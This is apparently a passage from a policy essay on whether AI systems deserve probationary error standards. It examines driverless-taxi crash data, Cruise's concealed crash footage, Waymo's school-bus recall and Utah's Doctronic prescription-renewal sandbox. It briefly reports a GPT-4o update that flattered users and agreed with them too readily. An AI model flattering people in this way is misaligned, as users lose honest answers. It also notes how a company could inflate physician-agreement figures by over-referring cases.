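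Young and colleagues could not tell how much of the July effect comes from inexperience and how much from two other possible causes, which Psychiatric News (2011) lists as poor supervision of trainees in new roles and the loss of knowledge about how the hospital works. An editorial published with the review suggested staggering the trainees' starting dates so that a hospital loses less of that knowledge at once.

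Replacing one AI model with another could cause a similar loss of knowledge. Nurses who have worked with the old version for a year may know that it is too sensitive to low blood pressure, or that it misses infections in elderly patients. If the hospital changes versions overnight, that knowledge may become useless or misleading, even if the new version is more accurate. If the hospital switched one ward at a time, some staff would still know the system they are using.

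No hospital sets a higher acceptable death rate for July, when new doctors start. The extra deaths that month are a failure of supervision or organisation that hospitals should fix, so they are a poor precedent for deliberately allowing a new AI more errors. They are better evidence that supervised beginners can still cause some extra harm, which anyone planning an AI probation should expect.

### One driver and one car

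Graduated licensing works partly because each beginner has only one car. New drivers in the Ohio study had about 143 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first year. If a company put an inexperienced driving system that crashed as often in 100,000 cars, there would be about 14,300 crashes in the first year. The fleet would be about three-quarters the size of the study's entire group of first-time licence holders under 25, and all the cars could share the same fault. A ban on night driving would reduce the number of crashes, but only a limit on the number of cars would bring the system's exposure close to that of one teenager.

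New drivers and junior doctors also have personal reasons to be careful. A driver may die in the crash they cause, and a doctor who harms a patient may lose a career that took ten years to build. An AI system has nothing comparable at stake. Its maker can lose money and reputation, but a large company can survive errors that would end one doctor's career, so regulators can't assume the company will be as careful as a new driver or doctor.

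Insurance makes beginners pay for some of the extra risk they create. British insurers consider age and experience when setting prices, and young drivers pay more because they are more likely to crash. A regulator could likewise require an AI company to hold insurance during probation, at a price that falls only as the system's record improves.

Tests for people also leave out much of what people already know. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes, and the examiner can assume that a 17-year-old understands that a child might follow a ball into the road. A driving system might pass the same test without having learned this. An AI may therefore need a harder entry test than a person does, as well as probation.

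### The need to train successors

The best justification for letting beginners practise on the public is that experienced people retire. If no hospital let trainees operate, patients would be safer this year, but in 30 years there would be hardly any surgeons left. Trainees can learn some skills only on real patients, so somebody has to be among their first. Today's patients benefit from the practice their surgeons had on earlier patients, so it seems reasonable to ask them to accept some of the same risk.

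This argument assumes that society needs the service to continue, that the service can't continue without newcomers, and that newcomers can't become good enough without practising on the public. All three assumptions are fairly clearly true for human surgeons, but any of them might be false for a particular AI product.

Society may need prescription renewals, but not from one particular company. If two AI systems already meet the normal standard, patients gain little by accepting extra errors so that a third can catch up. The third company could fairly reply that without newcomers, the first two would face no competition and could raise their prices. But it could also pay for more testing before release instead of asking patients to bear the risk.

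Developers need successors for their AI models, just as hospitals need successors for their surgeons. A hospital can't keep a surgeon at work until a trainee is equally good, because surgeons age, but a developer can usually keep the old version of a model running while it tests the new one. If the developer withdraws the old version before the new one is ready, perhaps because running both costs more, it has caused the shortage itself and can't use it to excuse the new version's errors.

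The case is stronger when human workers are disappearing. If a rural clinic has lost its last doctor and can't recruit another, an AI might be the only available replacement. Patients there might reasonably accept an AI that is worse than the doctor who left. But that wouldn't justify choosing a poor AI over a better one, or offering the same AI in a city with plenty of doctors.

The need to train successors can also be a reason to limit an AI probation. Junior doctors learn partly from routine cases, which a hospital would probably give to a new AI first. If the AI takes most of them, the next generation of doctors will get less practice. If the AI then proved unsafe, the hospital would have to give the work back to doctors who had rarely done it.

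## Whether deployed systems improve from their errors

The case for relaxing error standards for a new AI system depends on its error rate falling as people use it. Driverless taxis offer the best test of whether this happens, because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, their operators must report crashes to the US government, and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison.

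### California's three stages

A driverless-car company in California must test with a safety driver at the wheel, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Under rules adopted in April 2026, makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They also need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk.

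None of the stages permits worse driving. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety driver to obey traffic law even while the software is driving. To test without a driver, a company must certify that it designed the system to follow the same law, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* repeats the requirement for commercial service. The only exception is when safety requires breaking a rule.

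The stages differ in supervision and exposure. Members of the public can ride in a test vehicle only if nobody pays for the trip. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or permitted weather when public safety requires it. California has chosen the middle position, which keeps the standard and restricts the system. However, 50,000 miles is far too short to measure a crash rate.

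### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares all its crashes, regardless of fault, with police records of human crashes in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the places where its taxis drive most, and raises the human injury figure to account for unreported crashes.

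The table compares Waymo with human drivers at successive mileages. The 71.1-million-mile and latest figures come from Waymo's safety page, and the others come from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Hawkins and EVwire.

| Driverless miles | Crashes with any injury | Crashes that set off an airbag | Crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million (to October 2023) | 85% fewer | – | – |
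| 56.7 million | – | – | 85% fewer |
| 71.1 million | – | 71% fewer | – |
| 170 million | – | – | 92% fewer |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 82% fewer | 82% fewer | 94% fewer |
| 271.3 million (to June 2026) | 82% fewer | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |

The injury figures show no improvement. Waymo's rate rose from 0.41 injury crashes per million miles in the first study to 0.67 in the latest figures. The human rate also rose, from 2.80 to 3.77, because the later comparison covers more cities and weights the streets differently. But the first study's result rests on only about three crashes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 97% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo could have improved or got worse since then without the figures showing it.

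The airbag figures are more informative. Waymo had 34 of these crashes in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. It has had about 80 in total, which leaves about 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The rate fell by about half (95% confidence interval roughly 25% to 69%), while the human rate barely changed. The fall is almost the same without Austin and Atlanta, the newest of the five cities, but changes in Waymo's routes or counting methods could explain part of it.

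Serious crashes are still so rare that the percentages fluctuate. Waymo has had three, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, the interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo's own staff do most of this research, and some safety advocates call the data incomplete, as Hawkins reports. But the crash reports are public, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. Without the adjustment for unreported human crashes, Waymo still has about 74% fewer injury crashes than the human average. That average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, but Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent-model cars.

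Waymo's taxis probably got safer after they went into service. But the earliest study already found them far safer than the average driver, whereas the early cars in the RAND model were only 10% safer. Waymo didn't need a relaxed error standard to learn whatever it has learned from the public since then.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for testing without a driver.

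Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to fix the software fault and changed how they behave after a crash. But the DMV also accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service that December.

Any driverless car might need to check for a person underneath before it moves, so other companies could learn from the crash too, but only once they knew what had happened. A regulator that wants early errors to make the technology safer therefore has a reason to punish concealing an error more severely than the error itself.

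### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when it flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo's taxis generally slowed down or stopped, but in autumn 2025 some set off again too soon.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The taxis' software had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. The software could now classify a taxi waiting for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on.

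Waymo distributed the update widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers traced the cause in October. Every affected car received a repaired version between 5 and 17 November, and the company filed a formal recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

The Austin school district recorded 19 illegal school bus passings by Waymo vehicles, and The Robot Report says five came after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would fix the problem. Texas officials had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

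At least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account and adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software had detected that it might need to wait, and the mistake was the assistant's, so a regulator that counted only software errors would have missed it.

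In November 2026 NHTSA began an examination covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made further improvements and received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA had kept the total number of incidents confidential.

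Without the total number of incidents, "most" is hard to interpret. The fault was on the road for about two months before the fix, and many more school months have passed since. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 40 in the next seven school months. Two-thirds would have happened after the fix, yet the monthly number would have fallen from ten to fewer than six, while the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled. The fix may well have helped, but it clearly didn't end the problem, and an outsider can't tell how much of it remains.

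### Three ways to make fewer errors

A company can reduce its error rate by correcting faults that appeared in use, by building a better model, or by avoiding conditions its system handles badly. Public figures usually mix all three. Waymo, for example, combines results from many software releases, so the fall in its rate of crashes with airbag deployments can't show how much each of the three contributed.

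The school-bus repair and an earlier recall over collisions with chains and gates are both examples of correcting a fault found in use. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes the earlier recall, which covered software from before a November 2024 release. A company can't correct a field error until the system is in the field, but it can deploy the system with a safety driver, who can prevent the harm while the company keeps the recording.

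Better models usually need less public exposure, as with Microsoft's diagnostic system. A driving model does need recordings to learn from, and a large fleet collects more of them, but it collects them whether or not the cars drive badly.

Avoiding difficult conditions requires the least exposure, since a company can do it before release. Waymo also did it after release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo's taxis could slow down at a flooded lane on a fast road without stopping. The company had no complete repair ready, so by 20 April 2026 it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps across the fleet, according to the report. These changes would keep more taxis away from floods without making any of them better at recognising one.

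That was a sensible response, and regulators should encourage it. But a lower error rate doesn't show that the system has improved. Wisconsin's teenage drivers crashed less because they drove less, and a system's error rate can likewise fall because it handles different cases. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the mix of cases stayed the same.

### Could Waymo have found the fault without the public?

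Supervised driving would probably have missed the school-bus fault. NHTSA estimated that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. The fleet received 12 citations for passing school buses in the 50 days between the first and the last, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile supervised test would have had about a 4% chance of producing one. Not every pass led to a citation, but even if passes were three times as common as citations, the chance of seeing one would have been only about 12%.

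If the test did include a school bus at the wrong moment, a safety driver could have braked, and the company would have had its evidence without putting a child at risk. But nobody would have learned whether the car would have stopped by itself a second later.

Shadow mode could have worked well here. While a human driver waited behind the bus, the software would have signalled a decision to move, and that single disagreement is enough to show the fault. Shadow mode would have been less useful for the Cruise crash, because the worst part came after the collision, and by then a human driver might already have reacted differently.

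Engineers can simulate a rare event thousands of times. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation contains only what its designers put into it, including their assumptions about how people react. Engineers can easily simulate a bus with its lights flashing, but they are much less likely to think of a pedestrian thrown under their car by another car, or an assistant in Michigan who misreads the picture.

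The two errors support different conclusions. School buses are common and the law about them is clear, so Waymo could have simulated many bus stops before releasing the August update. Perhaps it did, but the simulations didn't include the relevant situation. Engineers didn't need to expose the public to that fault to find it. The Cruise crash is a better argument for real use, because some combinations of events are too strange to test in advance. But a system that drives well will also meet strange events if it drives far enough.

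### One fault, 3,067 cars

Waymo's recall report estimated that the defect that led its cars to pass school buses illegally was present in 100% of the 3,067 vehicles it covered. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but for many different reasons, such as being late for work, looking at a phone, or not knowing the law.

Counting errors as if they were independent is misleading when systems share faults. When 12 identical driverless taxis illegally pass buses, a single fault may be responsible, and it will cause more violations unless someone intervenes. Twelve human drivers who do the same may have unrelated problems, so correcting one driver does nothing about the others.

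A single repair can benefit every copy of a system, and Waymo's reached every copy in 12 days. The company installed the new version gradually, which was sensible because a faulty repair would also reach every copy. A slower release limits how many people are exposed to a new fault, though it leaves more people exposed to the old one.

The number of errors before a repair depends on how fast people notice the fault and how busy the fleet is:

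errors before the fix = errors per mile × miles per week × weeks until the fix

Eight weeks passed between the first known school-bus case and the end of the repair. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time, at two million miles a week, although some cars got the new version earlier. By March 2026 the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, so the same fault and the same delay would have caused twice as many errors. According to reports carried by Claims Journal, Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. A company that grows that much has to find and fix faults five times as fast to keep the number of errors per fault from rising.

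A company can also stop the errors before the repair is ready. Waymo restricted its taxis in bad weather while it worked on the flooding problem. It could also have kept them away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times in October 2025, once its engineers knew about the fault. Passengers would have had slightly worse service for a few weeks.

### Updates that make a system worse

The school-bus fault resulted from an update. Waymo's taxis had the feature for priority vehicles before August 2025, but it caused this behaviour only after the company changed the prediction software. Engineers call this a regression, meaning that a new version does worse at something the old one did well. The overall crash figures wouldn't have revealed the fault, because no taxi hit anything.

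Learning from users can also make a system worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It later explained that the update had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. People like being agreed with, so a system that learns from their approval may learn to agree.

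Updates also make it unclear whether a regulator's earlier approval still holds, but if every change needed a new approval, patients might wait months for a repair. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to avoid both problems with predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. The manufacturer describes its planned updates when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them together with the device.

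In the plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects eye disease in photographs and wants it to work with a new camera. The plan could require the company to test the updated version on 2,000 images from that camera and on the old test images. If the new version misses more disease than the plan allows on either set, the company can't release it under the plan. If it passes, the company can release it without applying again.

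Testing on the old images protects against regressions only in the cases those images contain. A similar plan for Waymo would have stopped the August update only if its tests had included the relevant case of a taxi waiting for a school bus. A plan also can't cover a change that nobody foresaw, and a device with a new use generally needs a new application.

Under these plans, the FDA gives the manufacturer advance permission to improve a device, but the device must be safe and effective before the first patient uses it. People sometimes treat the plans as a model for letting AI learn on the job, and in a sense they are, but they don't allow a manufacturer to sell an unacceptable product because it might improve.

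### When an early error makes later users safer

An early error can't help later users unless somebody notices it. Crashes are fairly easy to notice because companies have to report them. A crash report prompted the investigation described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). When a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, there is no such record, and many of the Austin cases came to light because the school buses carry cameras. Most AI services have no equivalent of those cameras. If a benefits chatbot wrongly tells a man that he doesn't qualify, he will probably believe it and never complain. The developer could run that chatbot for a year and learn almost nothing from thousands of errors.

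The people who notice an error also have to report it to someone who can act on it, and Cruise failed to do this. Engineers then have to find the cause, which they can do only if the company has kept the software version, the inputs and any human instructions from the time of the error. Without a record of the remote assistant's answer, the January passing would have looked like another software failure, and Waymo might have spent weeks repairing the wrong thing.

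Finally, the error has to be fixed before it recurs many more times, and someone has to check that the fix worked. A lasting fix across a fleet of thousands may prevent far more harm than the single error that led to it caused.

A regulator could check most of this before a trial starts. For example, it could plant a known fault in a test copy of the system and measure how long the company takes to find it, explain it and release a fix. A company that needs three months has a weak claim that errors harming its early users will lead to fixes that protect later ones.

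## What regulatory sandboxes waive, and what their trials have shown

A company that fixes its faults quickly may deserve a trial, but a regulator must still decide which rules to suspend during it. Several governments have done this through regulatory sandboxes. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is the most useful to examine because the state has published the contract, some early results and its replies to critics.

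### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label on an old prescription or pill bottle. Doctronic's software checks the details against Surescripts, a national source of prescription records. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether they have had the right blood tests. If the software finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic.

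If the database shows a newer dose, or the answers suggest a complication, the software passes the case to a doctor. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

### The rules Utah set aside

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division signed the agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. Besides waiving the licensing requirement, and discipline for physicians who are only named as prescribers, the agreement relaxes two telehealth rules:

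- The rule against prescribing solely on the basis of an online questionnaire or a history that the patient supplied. Doctronic counts as complying if it follows the steps above.
- The duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

The questionnaire rule probably matters more for safety. Patients forget things, and they can't report what they don't know, such as a decline in their kidney function since the last blood test. Doctronic also has prescription records from Surescripts, but those won't show a failing kidney either.

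The missing medical record could matter if a patient has a bad reaction, because an emergency doctor may want to know what the AI asked and what the patient answered. Doctronic promised to log every decision for others to review, so the information should exist, but the agreement doesn't entitle the patient to a copy. Officials have since told the medical board that they improved the requirements on health records and continuity of care, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

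The state's account of who is responsible doesn't quite match the contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an accountable practitioner behind every order, subject to the usual licensing standards. But the licensing division agreed in October 2025 not to discipline that practitioner if their only involvement in the renewal was allowing their name to be used.

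A state can waive only its own rules. Utah's agreement leaves federal law in force, including whatever powers the Food and Drug Administration has over Doctronic's software. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

### What an injured patient can do

The agreement leaves injured patients free to sue, but the company's terms of service restricted that right. Four researchers examined the terms in a paper on accountability in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which Nonalgorithmic summarises. They found that the terms denied any doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required patients to go to individual arbitration instead of court. So even if a state preserves every legal remedy, the company can get patients to sign some of them away when they request a $4 refill.

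The researchers also worried about how many parties share responsibility. When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain about a named, licensed and insured person. With Doctronic, the patient might have to choose among the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the pharmacy and the state.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that companies in its sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms, and must either insure themselves or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI. It is less clear whether an arbitration clause or a cap on damages counts as a broad disclaimer, and a court might decide that it does not.

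### Reports, extensions and ways out

Doctronic has to send the state a monthly report covering how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, what users complained about, and a random sample of good and bad cases. Doctronic must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". That condition is a serious limitation, because a woman hospitalized with a dangerous heart rhythm will tell the hospital, and perhaps her own doctor, but may never think to tell the website that renewed her pills.

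Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so the state can stop the trial without proving that anyone was harmed.

The contract lasts 12 months and could previously be extended once, by up to 12 more. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May, lets the office grant two extensions, so a trial can now last three years. It also requires the office to audit each trial regularly instead of relying on what the company reports.

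Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and the office says any continuation requires its approval. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients, which suggests that the state has extended the term.

*Utah Admin. Code 166-72-7*, in a version from January 2025, directs the office to decide on an extension by considering whether the company's participation has helped the state's research, how much more there is to learn, and whether new AI laws are coming. The rule doesn't mention safety, though it could count under "any other relevant factor". A trial that has produced hardly any evidence could look like a good candidate for extension because much remains to be learned.

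### Why the first 250 became the first 250 in each group

Press accounts of the trial's stages differ, partly because the state changed the stages. In the first stage, physicians check renewals before they go out. The original contract ended that stage after 250 patients in total.

A single total is a problem because nearly all the patients might be taking the same few drugs. If 200 of the first 250 wanted blood pressure pills and only two wanted blood thinners, the AI could have started renewing blood thinners by itself after a doctor had checked just two of those renewals.

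The office now counts each group of medicines separately. Doctronic has to fill 250 prescriptions in a group under full review, and then get the office's approval, before that group can move to the next stage. The office has also taken two drugs off the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Revising the terms during the trial was sensible, though a pharmacist who read the list before the trial began could have questioned either drug.

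The new rule is safer but slow. The original formulary sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, Doctronic needs 2,250 reviewed renewals to finish the first stage for all of them. It completed fewer than 600 between January and September. At that rate the first stage would take nearly three years, about as long as the law allows for the whole trial.

### What the first nine months produced

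In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot of Doctronic's prescription refill AI. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI referred the other 28% to a clinician.

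Doctronic has publicly quoted a different figure, 97% agreement. Both figures can be right, because 97% is how often at least one of two reviewing physicians agreed with the AI. The first physician therefore objected to 9% of the recommendations, and the second also objected in about a third of those cases.

Utah officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the AI, which was 91% of the time. If so, many of the disputed renewals may be cases on which reasonable doctors differ. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and there weren't many cases. The state has since started an independent review, which relies on 10 volunteer clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic.

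The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained data up to September, which the public radio station KUER published on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests, or about a quarter. That seems inconsistent with a 72% recommendation rate, unless the two figures measure different things. The 72% may exclude people who gave up halfway, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list.

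The lower figure, fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, matters more to someone who needs a refill. It works out to about two a day for the whole state. The trial may still improve access, but so far the AI has relieved very little of the shortage that justified it. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about things like round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

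In the same update, the office said that nobody had reported a serious incident and that the disagreements between the AI and physicians ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The later data are less reassuring because they include 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and that both reviewing physicians would have refused. That is about 2% if the physicians reviewed 600 renewals, and more if they reviewed fewer.

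Probably few of the 13 reached a patient, since a physician had to approve each renewal during the first stage. They are a better guide to what would happen without that approval. Once a group of drugs moves to the second stage, the AI sends each renewal before a physician reads it.

Nobody knows whether Doctronic's 2% is worse than ordinary practice. In its memorandum defending the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy admitted that there is little national data on how closely clinicians look at ordinary refill requests. The state could find out fairly cheaply by mixing a few hundred renewals from ordinary Utah clinics with Doctronic's, hiding which were which, and asking outside doctors to mark the unsafe ones. If the doctors rejected 4% of the clinics' renewals, Doctronic's 2% would look rather good.

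### Doctors' objections and the state's replies

The state's medical licensing board found out about the trial from the news after it had launched, even though Doctronic's proposal had presented the trial as a chance for the board to learn and promised to share the results with it. Perrone reports that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the program.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office and called for the program to stop. Its members were worried about automatically renewing drugs that have side effects or interact with other drugs. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

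Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, has made the argument most clearly. He says that when he sees patients after six months, their health or circumstances have often changed, so a drug that was right before may be wrong now. For example, doctors use blood tests to adjust the dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone on Doctronic's list, and a patient whose dose has become too high may feel well when answering the chatbot's questions.

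Doctronic promises to refer difficult cases to a doctor. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper also points out that the company's public materials don't show that the AI can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The state's first reply was that a physician checks every recommendation during the first stage. This is a good answer to a demand for an immediate halt, but it doesn't address the later stages, which are the point of the trial. The state also pointed to the memorandum's comparison with other services that prescribe without the full record. But the memorandum also cites evidence linking emergency doctors' reliance on Surescripts or the patient's own account to prescription discrepancies, particularly in people who take many medicines. The comparison may show that the AI is no worse than those services, but it doesn't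 show that the risk is small.

Eric Bressman, who has proposed licensing AI like a junior clinician, thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He published a longer critique, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah: A Flawed Regulatory Playbook* (Bressman, 2026).

Bressman has a strong case. The main evidence in Doctronic's proposal was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, co-written by the company's founders. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Those figures are respectable, but diagnosing a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug. Clinics process so many refill requests that Doctronic could have run its software on thousands of old ones and compared its decisions with the doctors', without changing anyone's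 treatment. A silent trial like that would probably have produced more cases in a week than the live trial did in nine months.

It wouldn't have shown how patients answer a chatbot without a doctor present, which is a fair reason to run a live trial as well. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, is more favourable than Bressman and calls the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards, including the early physician review.

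The critics seem to have changed the sandbox, though they didn't stop the trial. The medical board now has an AI working group that gives feedback on new proposals, and outside clinicians review each one before the state signs. Officials have also asked the board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

### The newer Utah trials

Utah has since admitted several other companies. Legion Health and August AI renew prescriptions, Nolla Health treats acne, and Expect Fitness provides physical therapy, which Stevens (2026) describes as postpartum care in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. In October 2026 the state also signed contracts with two large providers, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, according to *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026).

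The Nolla trial goes further than Doctronic's because the AI can start a treatment. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) calls it the first state-regulated path for an AI to issue initial prescriptions. But the treatment is mostly low-risk cream, and the AI can't prescribe pills. It also has to turn away children, pregnant patients and anyone with severe acne. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription.

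These trials also have something that the Doctronic contract lacked, which is a pass mark:

| Trial | What the AI does | Agreement with physicians needed to leave the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 common medicines | Measured, but the original contract sets no minimum |
| Legion | Renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants | Above 98% over 250 requests |
| Nolla | Diagnoses and treats mild acne | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops, over hundreds of cases |

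Legion can have at most four of its first 250 decisions rejected by physicians. Its approval rate then has to stay above 99% over the next 1,000 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, which means at most nine rejections.

Doctronic's early results would fail Legion's test whichever figure the state used. They would pass Nolla's 95% threshold if a renewal counts as agreed when either of two doctors accepts it, but fail if only the first doctor's opinion counts. A pass mark is therefore of little use unless the contract defines agreement.

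Legion's 98% threshold may also be stricter than doctors could meet. If two physicians reviewing Doctronic's cases agree with each other only about 91% of the time, neither would reach 98% when judged against the other. Reviewers might disagree less about renewing antidepressants for stable patients than about a list of 190 drugs, but a score of 99% could also mean that they were agreeing with the system without reading the cases.

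A company can raise its agreement rate without improving its AI's judgement by referring more of the doubtful cases to a doctor. At Doctronic's early rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and the first physician would reject about 65 of them. If the AI instead referred the 100 renewals it was least certain about, and those included 55 of the 65, it would recommend 620 and the physician would reject about 10. Agreement would rise from 91% to more than 98%.

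That would improve safety, and officials say excess caution is a good sign. But 100 more patients would have to find a doctor, which was the problem the AI was supposed to solve. A regulator therefore needs to track the referral rate as well as the agreement rate, or a company could pass with an AI that refers almost every patient to a doctor.

The newer trials also have a firmer rule for emergencies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says companies must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, after which a doctor must again review every case.

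### Waiving the rule or waiving the fine

Doctronic's agreement mostly suspends rules. Utah can also leave a rule in place but treat violations leniently. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* offers capped penalties and "cure periods", in which a company can correct a violation before the state punishes it.

Utah signed its first AI regulatory mitigation agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, the maker of a mental wellness app for teenagers. If the app strays into conversations that only a licensed therapist may have, the company gets 30 days to correct the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. The app must also alert a trusted adult in severe cases. That safeguard is important because 30 days is a reasonable time to rewrite software, but a teenager who gets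 bad advice may need help immediately.

The European Union also relaxes the penalty. Article 57 of its AI Act provides for national sandboxes where companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's guidance, normally before the systems go on the market. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act. It remains liable for any damage it causes others, and the regulator can suspend the testing if it finds serious risks that the company can't reduce.

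This is a form of relaxed error standard for a company whose AI turns out to be less accurate than the Act requires. The regulator won't fine the company, but anyone its AI injures can still seek compensation under the usual rules. A company that can't be fined for an honest mistake also has less reason to conceal it. Cruise hid its footage partly because it could lose its permits.

Article 60 covers tests on the public outside a sandbox, for certain high-risk uses such as hiring. These tests can last six months and be extended once for up to six more. Except in some police work, the people involved must give informed consent and can withdraw. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. A company could meet that condition when rejecting job applications, because a human can reopen them, but it would be much harder to meet for a prescription renewal that nobody checks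 until the patient has taken the pills.

If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat its test plan as approved, unless national law provides otherwise. This rule has the same weakness as the Cicero Institute's bill, since an overworked regulator could approve a risky test without reviewing it.

An amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, companies gain little from immunity from fines for breaching those duties, so they have less reason to join a sandbox.

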